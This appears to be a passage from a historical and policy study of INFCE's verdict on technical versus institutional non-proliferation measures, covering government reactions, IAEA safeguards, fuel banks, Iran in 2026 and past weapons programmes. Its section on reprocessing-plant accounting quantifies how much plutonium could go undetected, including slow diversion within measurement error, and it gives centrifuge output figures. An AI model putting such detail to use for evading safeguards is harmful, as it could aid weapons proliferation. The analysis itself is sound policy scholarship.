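The Commission concluded from INFCE that the American attempt to develop "alternative and futuristic" fuel cycles was not at all likely to bring the hoped-for results. It also thought INFCE had "by and large" confirmed the European Community's position on plutonium. The Community wanted to keep the option of recycling plutonium in both ordinary reactors and breeders, which meant reprocessing spent fuel.

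Its point about alternative cycles was fair but came late. Smith had told Carter in July 1979 that INFCE would produce no technical fix, and by 1980 American policy depended mainly on postponing reprocessing, which needed no new technology.

The Community's point about recycling does not follow from INFCE's verdict on technical measures. If redesigning a reprocessing plant does little to stop its owner from misusing it, that is a reason to build fewer of them. The Commission's own list of institutional measures includes limiting the number of reprocessing, plutonium-fuel and enrichment plants. The Community's position had better support elsewhere in INFCE, in the forecasts of uranium shortage, which turned out to be wrong, and in the finding that no fuel cycle was in itself incompatible with non-proliferation.

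The Commission said it was an illusion to expect an easy political consensus, and it still feared that some governments would disrupt nuclear trade or discriminate against technologies such as plutonium recycling. It wanted the Community to insist in future negotiations that countries could choose their own technology, as long as they kept their non-proliferation commitments.

West Germany took a similar view at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1980. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Twentieth Plenary Meeting* (1981), the West German delegate called proliferation "essentially a political problem" that purely technical means could not solve, and said that INFCE had confirmed his government's policy. He argued that countries could legitimately choose different fuel cycles because no general judgement about their risks could hold both now and in the future. But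 the lack of a permanent ranking does not show that every choice was equally safe in the 1980s, when a buyer of West German reprocessing technology, such as Brazil, would have it.

At the same meeting, the French delegate supported research on "non-proliferative techniques", but also respect for national decisions that were technically and economically justified. France was halfway through building the Super-Phénix breeder and planned two reprocessing plants at La Hague, each able to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel contained 1 per cent plutonium, each plant could separate 8 tonnes a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. France already had nuclear weapons, so the proliferation risk came mainly from plutonium that might go to other countries. The delegate warned against adding conditions to uranium sales, because buyers would look for suppliers who did not impose them.

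The Dutch delegate gave the most careful reading, recognizing that a measure can be useful without being sufficient. According to the IAEA's record, he said that technical measures alone could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it was still worth trying to reduce the amount of directly usable material. He saw particular merit in further studies of co-processing and co-conversion. The U.S. Department of Energy's assessment supports him more on co-processing than on co-conversion.

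Austria drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. The UN General Assembly's *53rd Plenary Meeting* (1980) records its delegate saying that no fuel cycle was truly resistant to proliferation, although different types of nuclear programme carried significantly different risks. He argued that, without a "technical fix", governments should concentrate on strengthening the political incentives to give up the weapons option. He regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, as the most important barrier. His conclusion follows more directly from the political nature of the decision to acquire weapons than INFCE's emphasis on storage schemes and plant ownership does.

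The British government was noncommittal in public. Hansard (1980) records an MP asking in February whether INFCE had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing. The minister, Norman Lamont, replied only that the government would consider the findings and any implications for its policies. Britain had less need than others to claim victory, since it already sold reprocessing to foreign customers and INFCE did not require it to stop.

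### The American reading

Smith told the final plenary that the United States "can prudently defer moves implying a commitment" to a plutonium economy. Hanrahan supported this position in the statement he drafted for the nuclear regulators, citing INFCE's conclusions on long-term storage, direct disposal and the small economic advantage of recycling plutonium in light-water reactors.

These conclusions show that deferral was possible, but not that it was necessary. Hanrahan's draft also omits INFCE's more favourable view of breeder economics, which appears in the summary he attached. Both he and the Commission quoted INFCE selectively, but he claimed only that American policy was consistent with INFCE, while the Commission argued that INFCE had proved the Community right.

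Van Doren had explained the reasons for deferral more fully in Bonn. He thought existing types of reactor could run for their expected lifetimes without recycled plutonium. Stored spent fuel would remain in reserve, so he preferred to call the policy "stow-away" rather than "throw-away". Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would waste material that breeders might use far more efficiently later. Separating plutonium before a particular breeder needed it would mean paying heavily now for a possible future benefit, and would create a stockpile that someone might steal, seize or misuse.

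This is a strong argument about timing, and it does not require any fuel cycle to be proliferation-proof. It is also consistent with the verdict on technical measures. If no design can reliably protect separated plutonium from the government that holds it, a country can reduce the risk by not separating plutonium before it is needed. But Van Doren counted it as an advantage that spent fuel becomes easier to reprocess as its fission products decay, and this decay also makes reprocessing easier for a weapons programme.

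By September 1980 Smith was looking for common ground. He told the IAEA's General Conference that nuclear power might not be the most likely route to a bomb, but that every fuel cycle carried risks planners should consider. He called better safeguards essential and wanted plants designed for easier inspection. He also said the slowdown in nuclear construction gave governments more time to agree on what to do. His approach gave technical design a smaller role than Carter had given it in 1977. Design would help inspectors, but nobody would expect it alone to stop an owner from using a plant for weapons.

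### Japan and the developing countries

Japan used milder language than the Commission but changed its plans no more than France did. Its delegate told the IAEA that INFCE had brought views on the fuel cycle closer together. He also said that the Tokai plant would soon be in full operation and that Japan was preparing to build a reprocessing plant large enough for its future needs. Japan had few energy resources and had wanted from the beginning to use plutonium in breeders. Because it accepted IAEA safeguards and belonged to the NPT, the finding on technical measures gave it little reason to stop.

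Developing countries were more concerned with who would be allowed to have sensitive plants. Paulo Nogueira Batista of Brazil, which had bought West German enrichment and reprocessing technology, argued their case in Bonn nine months before INFCE ended. He said that countries without nuclear weapons had accepted safeguards in the 1950s in return for the benefits of nuclear energy, and in the late 1960s had given up the right to make weapons in return for full access to civilian technology. Now, he said, the suppliers were refusing them enrichment and reprocessing even if they put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

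Batista doubted that fear of proliferation was the suppliers' only motive, and objected that nuclear-weapon states were still making plutonium for bombs. His account omits the awkward fact that Brazil had not joined the NPT and so had not made the promise he described. But many countries had made that promise, and for them his complaint was reasonable.

At the General Conference, India, also outside the treaty, complained that the IAEA's annual report drew attention to unsafeguarded plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The report did not mention such plants in nuclear-weapon states, which had far more of them. The Indian delegate warned that buyers might feel forced to abandon their existing obligations unless suppliers made binding promises. Iraq had ratified the treaty early, which gave it a better formal claim to the bargain, though American officials regarded it as a problem country.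 Its delegate said that the NPT discriminated between countries and that suppliers should ask for nothing beyond what the treaty required.

These objections were to the measures INFCE considered most promising. A government could in principle use co-processing at a reprocessing plant in any country. But limiting the number of plants means some countries have them and others do not, and in 1980 most of those that had them were rich or already had nuclear weapons. Putting institutions ahead of technical measures may have been correct, but it moved the argument to the question on which buyers and suppliers disagreed most.

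### Was the verdict too convenient?

The governments that welcomed INFCE most warmly were often those building reprocessing plants or breeders. The Soviet Union, which co-chaired the breeder group, had already called its final document balanced and objective, according to an IAEA record of December 1979. If INFCE had found technical measures vital, such governments might have faced demands to redesign their plants. Putting safeguards and institutions first let them keep building while they discussed arrangements that mostly did not exist yet. The Dutch delegate acknowledged that political factors had sometimes inevitably been prominent in the discussions.

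American officials complained in 1979 that INFCE's institutional measures were vague, and its results largely support that complaint. Hanrahan noted that the nature of a proposed International Nuclear Fuel Authority was "not yet clear". The Commission reported that INFCE had not examined in depth how to set up a fuel bank or an emergency supply network. INFCE favoured multinational plants but warned that they would be difficult to establish and could spread sensitive technology to more countries. It also asked how many countries would offer sites for international storage of spent fuel, and expected national stores to be the most realistic solution in the near future.

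International plutonium storage had the widest support, partly because each government could imagine a version that suited it. The IAEA would hold countries' surplus plutonium and release it for peaceful use. The United States wanted rigorous criteria for release. West Germany wanted "reasonable conditions" that took account of the need for fuel, and the Commission did not want the scheme to hinder the legitimate activities of the Community's nuclear industry. Iraq did not want it to lead to any additional controls. The scheme would be valuable mainly because the IAEA could refuse or delay a release, but these positions were hardest to reconcile on that point.

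But a convenient finding can still be correct, and governments that gained nothing from the judgement on technical measures also supported it. The United States had more reason than anyone to find a technical solution, yet its own study concluded that no technical measure for plutonium would remove the danger of a government taking over its plant. Austria had no reprocessing industry to protect, since its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. Chemists can also check much of the reasoning independently, because it concerns a plant's ability to separate uranium from plutonium. The critics of reprocessing had interests too. The United States could wait for breeders partly because it had plenty of uranium.

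The charge of convenience has more force against the claim that safeguards and institutions would do better. Safeguards had some independent support, since the U.S. Department of Energy had found that physical barriers helped against a government only where inspectors were present. The argument for institutions was plausible, but there was very little experience with the schemes INFCE considered. In an assessment of INFCE's technical results, Farinelli thought that worthwhile measures would probably be institutional and that technical measures could make them more effective. This view is more useful than simply ranking the two kinds of measure, because an international plant with hard-to-alter equipment might be safer than an international plant without such equipment or a national plant with it.

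*Next steps after INFCE*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report on American policy, considered two ways to begin: governments could first agree on rules for releasing and using plutonium, or first create an institution to control it. According to the report, governments would find it hard to agree on strict rules unless they eventually left the decisions to an international plutonium management authority. Such an authority would need enough independence to refuse a government its own plutonium, and only the governments themselves could grant it that independence.

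## The safeguards and institutions that were to carry the load

Most of the institutions that INFCE preferred to technical fixes did not exist in 1980, but inspectors were already applying IAEA safeguards in dozens of countries.

### How inspectors check a declared plant

An NPT member that has no nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and put it under safeguards. It also gives the agency each plant's design, so that inspectors know where material should be and how someone could remove it. The inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of being caught.

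The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator records everything that enters or leaves each part of the site and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors then compare the records with the stock:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If nothing were missing and every measurement were perfect, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

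At a power reactor, inspectors mostly count, because fuel arrives and leaves in numbered assemblies. Between visits they rely on containment and surveillance, which means seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras that record movements. A broken seal doesn't prove anything by itself, but inspectors then have to remeasure the contents, which they can skip if the seal is intact.

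The IAEA bases its detection timetable on how quickly a state could turn each material into weapon parts. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Each period is at least as long as the agency's longest estimate of the conversion time, so a well-prepared state could finish converting the material before inspectors noticed it was gone.

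Carlson, Spector and Pomper (2018) argue in *The Other Fissile Material* that a state could make separated plutonium into weapons too quickly for others to prevent it, even if inspectors detected the diversion at once. This is a serious limit on safeguards, but it applies much less to a country that has only reactors and low-enriched fuel, where a warning could come months before the material was ready.

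### A plant that separates eight tonnes a year

Accounting is hardest at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through tanks and pipes in solution. Japan's plant at Rokkasho, like each of the French plants at La Hague, has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA has long assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent for reprocessing plants. For a plant of this size, that is 80 kg of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities.

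The 80 kg is the typical size of the error (one standard deviation) when nobody has taken anything. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with nothing taken triggers it only one year in twenty, it goes off at about 132 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm would reach 95 per cent only if a thief or a government took twice that much, about 263 kg. If they took a single significant quantity, the chance would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if they took nothing.

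Inspectors can improve on this by drawing up the balance more often.

| Balance drawn up | Plutonium processed in the period | 1% uncertainty | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (2.7) |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg (0.6) |

The weekly figure is too optimistic because it ignores the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment, which does not shrink when the period gets shorter. Frequent balances also do little to detect slow diversion. An owner who took 700 grams a month would have more than 8 kg after a year, with every monthly balance well within the normal error.

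If the errors are random, they partly cancel over the twelve months, and the uncertainty for the year falls to about 23 kg. But if an instrument always reads slightly low, the errors accumulate and the uncertainty is 80 kg again.

Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with methods that detect movements of plutonium. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities planned a permanent presence, an on-site laboratory, instruments that continuously measure the level and density of liquid in the tanks, cameras, and radiation detectors. Inspectors also examined the plant during construction, when they could still look for unexplained pipes. An owner would have to get plutonium past these systems as well as falsify the accounts. That is much harder than falsifying the accounts alone, though nobody can express the combined protection in kilograms.

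At two plants, the accounts and the physical checks have differed. At Britain's THORP plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, for several months before the operator found it in April 2005. The plutonium never left the sealed cell, so containment worked, but the accounting was slow to reveal the leak. At Tokai, Japan reported in 2003 that the plant's plutonium output since 1977 was 206 kg less than the spent fuel should have contained. After a long investigation, officials reduced the gap to 59 kg, about seven significant quantities, mainly by revising their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much the fuel had originally held. Nobody has shown that any of it was diverted.

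### Looking for plants that nobody declared

This accounting covers only material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and IAEA members agreed that the agency needed wider powers. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign.

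A state with a protocol in force has to declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles may reveal uranium enriched to a level the state never declared. They still cannot go anywhere they like without giving a reason.

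The Additional Protocol went further than anything INFCE had proposed, and it is in force in more than 140 states. It is probably the largest improvement in the non-proliferation system since 1980. Its weakness is that it is voluntary. Brazil, which has its own enrichment plant, has long refused to sign, and Iran applied the protocol provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

### Plutonium in international custody

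International plutonium storage was meant to reduce how long states held separated plutonium by having the IAEA store any surplus. The agency would not have needed a new treaty, because its 1957 Statute already authorises it to require states to deposit excess plutonium with it, and to return the plutonium when they need it. According to Carlson and colleagues, no member state has tried to activate these provisions.

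INFCE favoured international plutonium storage but noted that many issues had to be resolved before countries would accept it. An IAEA expert group worked on them from 1978 to 1982 without settling who would decide when a country could have its plutonium back. The director general then asked the agency's board to approve further work, but it did not. Carlson and colleagues explain that the countries with civilian plutonium saw no need for multilateral involvement.

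In the later 1990s, nine governments agreed on a much weaker substitute. Under guidelines that the IAEA published in 1998, they report how much civilian plutonium they hold and follow common principles for managing it, but each country keeps its own plutonium. The reports have made the problem more visible but have not reduced it. Britain held 133.5 tonnes at the end of 2016, or nearly 17,000 significant quantities, and France's stock had grown by more than a tonne a year for two decades. By 2018 the world's civilian stocks were substantially larger than its military ones.

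The failure mattered less for proliferation than these amounts suggest. Most of the plutonium is in countries that already have nuclear weapons, and Japan, the main exception, has a strong record of commitment to not acquiring them. Carlson and colleagues think this is one reason governments have worked harder to remove highly enriched uranium from civilian use than to reduce plutonium. Storage also would not have physically stopped a government from seizing plutonium held in its own country, although everyone would have known at once.

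### Spent fuel that nobody else wants

International management of spent fuel was meant to give countries with full storage pools an alternative to reprocessing. INFCE had doubted that sites could be found, and no international store followed after a second IAEA expert group finished studying the idea in 1982. Another expert group reported in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) that there was still no international market for disposing of spent fuel. It expected shared repositories to bring major economic benefits and substantial non-proliferation benefits, but also to face legal and political obstacles and public opposition in many countries. It advised countries with small nuclear programmes to pursue national and shared solutions at the same time.

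The closest arrangement to INFCE's idea has been a service from a single supplier. Russia agreed to fuel the Bushehr reactor in Iran and to take back the spent fuel. This removes the plutonium from Iran, but it depends on relations with Russia and covers only fuel that Russia supplied.

INFCE was right that storage affects decisions about reprocessing. In Japan, people living near reactors opposed keeping spent fuel there for long periods, and Carlson and colleagues call this opposition a major factor in the country's commitment to reprocessing. A shared store might have removed that pressure, but another community would have had to accept the fuel.

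### Sharing plants without sharing the technology

INFCE hoped that joint ventures in enrichment and reprocessing might eventually lead to regional fuel cycle centres, though it worried that shared plants could spread sensitive technology.

In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He left with centrifuge designs that became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Sharing the technology among three countries and their contractors gave more people access to it, but Urenco's multinational ownership did not cause the theft, since a purely Dutch company could also have employed Khan.

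EURODIF, a second European company, avoided most of this problem. It enriched uranium only in France, and its foreign partners contributed money in return for enriched uranium. The IAEA's expert group thought this arrangement limited diversion, secret parallel programmes and the spread of technology. The group also viewed Urenco favourably, which a committee of the three governments supervises, and judged that strong oversight could make it extremely difficult for one country to take over such a plant.

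A shared plant can hardly keep its technology secret and also make its customers independent of the host, because partners without access to the technology have to trust the country that has it. Under the Shah, Iran lent a billion dollars to the French side of the EURODIF project and acquired an indirect share in the company. Iran never received enriched uranium from EURODIF, partly because its new government cancelled the contract after the 1979 revolution and later fell out with France over the terms. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

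The expert group compared three broad choices. Suppliers or the IAEA could guarantee services without changing who owned the plants, governments could convert national plants to joint ownership, or they could build new joint plants. For reprocessing, conversion looked unattractive because it would spread know-how and because customers might get separated plutonium back. In addition, all the existing plants outside Japan were in states that had nuclear weapons or were outside the NPT, so many would have needed safeguards for the first time. There was also little reason to build new plants, since the group expected existing capacity and the plants under construction to cover demand for about two decades.

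The market had also weakened the case for joint enrichment plants. The expert group found that one nuclear power plant in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies over two years. A customer with that much choice has little reason to pay for a share in a plant. Russia nevertheless opened an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in 2007, which Kazakhstan and a few other countries joined. Like EURODIF's partners, they own shares without receiving the technology. Governments have not created any multinational reprocessing plants since INFCE.

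### A fuel bank and rules for supply

Buyers worried that a supplier might cut them off for political reasons, which gave them an argument for building their own sensitive plants. INFCE considered two kinds of insurance. Electricity companies could form an emergency network and lend one another uranium from their stocks, as some in Europe and the United States already did informally. Alternatively, supplier and buyer countries could set up an international bank with its own stock of natural and low-enriched uranium, or claims on such a stock. Hanrahan adds that the bank would help a country whose supplier had defaulted, unless the country had caused the default by breaking its non-proliferation promises.

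Almost forty years passed before such a bank was filled. The IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, after an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offered $50 million on condition that governments contributed twice as much. Kazakhstan provided the site, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, and the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly three and a half years' supply for one large reactor.

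A country can buy from the bank if its supply has failed for political reasons and it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with no unresolved compliance problems. It does not have to give up enrichment. The expert group had expected such a guarantee to require countries to give up enrichment and have an Additional Protocol, but many developing countries would not accept a bank that limited their rights. The compromise made the bank possible but removed much of its direct effect on the spread of enrichment plants. The bank also does not supply finished fuel assemblies, so a country would still need a manufacturer willing to make them for its reactor.

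No country drew on the bank in its first five years. That the ordinary market rarely fails is a better explanation than that the bank's existence reassures buyers. INFCE had found that governments interrupted few supplies up to 1980. Insurance against a rare event can be worth having at this price, but it is unlikely to change the plans of a government that wants its own plant for prestige, independence or a weapons option.

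Under some supply contracts, the seller had a right of prior consent, so the buyer needed the seller's permission before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to another country. Buyers feared that sellers would use this right arbitrarily. INFCE suggested that the parties agree on the criteria for consent before signing a long-term contract, or at the latest before the fuel went into a reactor.

The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980 to negotiate general principles. It was open to all members, so the disagreements that INFCE had avoided by not negotiating came back. Suppliers wanted room to add conditions as risks changed, while buyers wanted promises that nobody could change later. The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreement.

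The exporters went on making rules among themselves. Their group, which had grown out of the London talks, agreed in 1992 to supply reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if all of those countries' nuclear activities were under safeguards. The group exempted India in 2008, and that year the United States gave India advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel in a safeguarded plant. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in their agreements with Washington, while Vietnam declared only that it did not intend to reprocess.

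These bargains have probably kept some sensitive plants from being built, but they are not the consistent criteria envisaged in INFCE. American policy towards Saudi Arabia has been equally political. Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that Washington had tried for years to tie a nuclear agreement to a defence pact and to Saudi recognition of Israel. When American officials announced a deal in July 2026, they insisted that it contained non-proliferation safeguards.

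### Iran in late 2026

Iran is the hardest current test of both inspection and shared enrichment. In the spring of 2025, American negotiators proposed that Iran join a regional consortium to enrich uranium. Iranian officials were willing to discuss a consortium but wanted the enrichment done in Iran, while the Americans wanted enrichment in Iran to end. The two sides disagreed about where the plant would be and who could seize it, the same issues on which Urenco's model differed from EURODIF's.

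On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had been unable to check these sites for seventeen months.

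Seals and cameras are of little use after such a gap, because inspectors can no longer show that the material is where they last saw it. If Iran readmitted them, they would have to rebuild the accounts from new measurements and whatever records survived. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

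The terms that reached the press that autumn mostly concerned limits and stockpiles rather than shared ownership. The New Indian Express's *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026) described a draft under which Iran might send its highly enriched uranium to a third country. Ten days later, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), a summary of an Al Arabiya story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap enrichment in Iran at 3.67 per cent. Reaching that level takes about 64 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent, so the cap would be useful mainly if inspectors could also limit the stockpile and the number of centrifuges.

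A shared plant may still have been under discussion. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported on 5 November that mediators had made concrete proposals, but the officials who confirmed this gave no details. Iran sent its own proposal, which it said it would discuss only after Washington had met seven demands. Its nuclear chief had already refused to give up enrichment or hand over uranium, according to Arab News' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026). *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 2 December the talks had stalled and President Trump had said that Washington was no longer seeking an agreement. There was still no shared plant and no agreed way to resume inspections.

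### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. In the spring of 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York and, for the third review conference in a row, could not agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

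Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concluded that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since a single dispute had also deadlocked each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences. But the 2026 conference's president said that more than one section of the text had caused difficulties. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, also found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Removing the sentence on Iran might have allowed the conference to agree on a document, but these divisions would have remained.

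The conference's failure to reach agreement made new institutions less likely, because a fuel bank with stricter conditions or a universal Additional Protocol would need the same kind of agreement. Existing legal duties did not change, and inspections continued elsewhere. The attacks may do more lasting damage, because a government deciding whether to open its plants to inspectors now has to consider that Iran's safeguarded sites were bombed. But it should also consider that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before the bombing began.

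### What governments would accept

Safeguards did much of what INFCE expected of them, and after 1997 they covered more than it had asked for, but the new institutions fell far short of its expectations. Urenco and EURODIF, the best examples of multinational plants, both predate INFCE. The fuel bank works but is small, the reporting guidelines do not limit anyone's plutonium, and the exporters wrote the supply rules without the buyers.

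Governments were generally more willing to share information with the IAEA than to give up control. A country that signs an Additional Protocol accepts intrusive visits but keeps its plants, its material and its right to build more. Under international plutonium storage, it would have had to request the return of its own plutonium. Countries that gave up enrichment or reprocessing, such as the United Arab Emirates, had no large plants to lose and got American nuclear cooperation in return.

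Unequal treatment, which developing countries had complained about in 1980, made this reluctance worse. A plan that put every sensitive plant under international control would have addressed the complaint, but France, Britain and the Soviet Union did not want to hand over theirs.

Governments also needed the institutions less than INFCE expected. The plutonium economy it forecast never developed, and few countries without nuclear weapons went on to reprocess on a large scale. The slow growth of nuclear power therefore limited some of the risks that multinational plants and plutonium storage were meant to address. This was lucky and might not last if many more countries built reactors and wanted to make their own fuel.

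## What later weapons programmes and assessments show

Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq and Iran took part in INFCE, and Iran co-chaired its group on enrichment. While the working groups were meeting, South Africa made its first highly enriched uranium and Pakistan was building a secret centrifuge plant. These four countries and North Korea are the obvious cases for testing INFCE's conclusion that technical measures have only a limited influence on proliferation.

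### Five weapons programmes

| Country | Weapons material | Where it came from | Would a technical measure on INFCE's list have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Highly enriched uranium, later also plutonium | Secret centrifuge plant, outside safeguards | No |
| South Africa | Highly enriched uranium | Publicly known pilot enrichment plant, outside safeguards | No |
| Iraq | Highly enriched uranium (no bomb completed) | Secret enrichment plants; fuel from declared research reactors | Only the 1990 plan to use reactor fuel |
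| North Korea | Plutonium, later also highly enriched uranium | Reactor and reprocessing plant, declared in 1992; centrifuge plant, revealed in 2010 | No |
| Iran | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent (no known bomb) | Centrifuge plants, at first secret and later under safeguards | No |

Pakistan ordered a reprocessing plant from France in 1976 to obtain plutonium, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that such pressure may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment. Centrifuges built to the designs that A. Q. Khan had obtained in the Netherlands could each do an estimated 2 to 5 separative work units a year. At that rate, between 1,100 and 2,700 machines could produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in a year. Measures for protecting plutonium were irrelevant to an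 enrichment plant because it contained no plutonium. Withholding the French plant, an institutional measure, closed the route that Bhutto had planned, but Pakistan found another and tested its first bombs in May 1998.

South Africa presented its enrichment plant at Valindaba as a step towards a commercial industry, and refused to put it under safeguards. It built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The plant also made fuel enriched to about 45 per cent for a research reactor. Converting that reactor to low-enriched fuel would have removed a civilian reason for making highly enriched uranium, but the plant was not inspected, so the government did not have to give inspectors a reason.

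Iraq spent most of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium in undeclared plants, mainly with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started an emergency programme to recover highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors and build one bomb within months. The Gulf War stopped the work. The plan would have been impossible if the reactors had used low-enriched fuel, a measure INFCE supported. France had reportedly offered a lower-enriched fuel for Osirak, the larger reactor it was supplying, but Iraq refused it.

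North Korea made its first plutonium in a small graphite reactor that ran on natural uranium, and separated it in its own plant, so no supplier could insist on co-processing or spiking. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze the reactor in return for a promise of two light-water reactors, which Washington considered harder to misuse. The new reactors were never finished, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Safeguards had detected the cheating more than a decade before the test, but other governments could not permanently stop the weapons programme.

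Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Engineers had earlier converted that reactor from highly enriched uranium to fuel of this level, which gave Iran a civilian reason to complete nine tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb. Several kilograms of the old highly enriched uranium also stayed in Iran as irradiated fuel. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is more than ten significant quantities and has had about 98 per cent of the enrichment work done.

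### The route that INFCE underestimated

These governments mostly built their own plants or hid them, so safer designs for civilian plants elsewhere would not have stopped them. In the National Research Council's *Policy Makers' Perspectives on Key Nonproliferation Issues* (2011), Richard Stratford of the U.S. State Department said that, to his knowledge, nobody had used plutonium from a commercial light-water reactor in an explosive. This fits INFCE's view that civilian power was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to get a bomb.

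Four of the five countries relied mainly on uranium, but INFCE had concentrated on plutonium, partly because it expected reprocessing to spread. Apart from better safeguards, its technical measures did almost nothing about enrichment plants. It judged that altering a civilian plant would be extremely difficult, and its remit did not cover secret plants unconnected to the civilian fuel cycle.

In the National Research Council's *Technical Assessment of Proliferation Resistance* (2011), Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell University, described a shift from reprocessing to enrichment. Of the seven national attempts to get a bomb before 1970, six succeeded, and six relied mainly on reprocessing. Of the nine after 1970, only three succeeded, and seven relied mainly on enrichment. Way thought that export controls had made reprocessing plants and heavy water harder to buy, just as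 centrifuges, which are easier to hide, were becoming available. The lower success rate is some evidence that institutional measures worked, though the numbers are small. If attempts in both periods had been equally likely to succeed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eighteen.

Khan's network then sold or passed on what Pakistan had learned. According to Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, Libya, Iran and North Korea all received centrifuge information from it. Heinonen calculated that a state with about 2,100 later-model Iranian centrifuges ready to run and a supply of uranium enriched to 4 per cent could have its first metal weapon parts in 4.3 months. Within nine months of starting, it could have 69.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or two and a half significant quantities.

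R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, went further, arguing from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could build a basic machine without foreign help or export-controlled materials. If he is right, both halves of INFCE's verdict look weaker, because neither redesigning civilian plants nor limiting who could buy them would do much. Libya's experience suggests some caution, however. The country bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but never got a working plant, and gave up in 2003. Way likewise warned that information is hard to use without practical experience.

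Any list of weapons programmes also omits governments that considered one and decided it would be too difficult, and these may have left only a few memoranda or no record at all. The five cases therefore probably understate the effect of technical barriers. The same bias applies to institutions, because the list also omits governments that joined the NPT and never considered weapons again. Stratford's observation is also ambiguous. Governments may have left power-reactor plutonium alone because easier routes existed, or because radiation and inspectors made it unattractive, and the historical record is not enough to separate these explanations.

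### How analysts now define resistance

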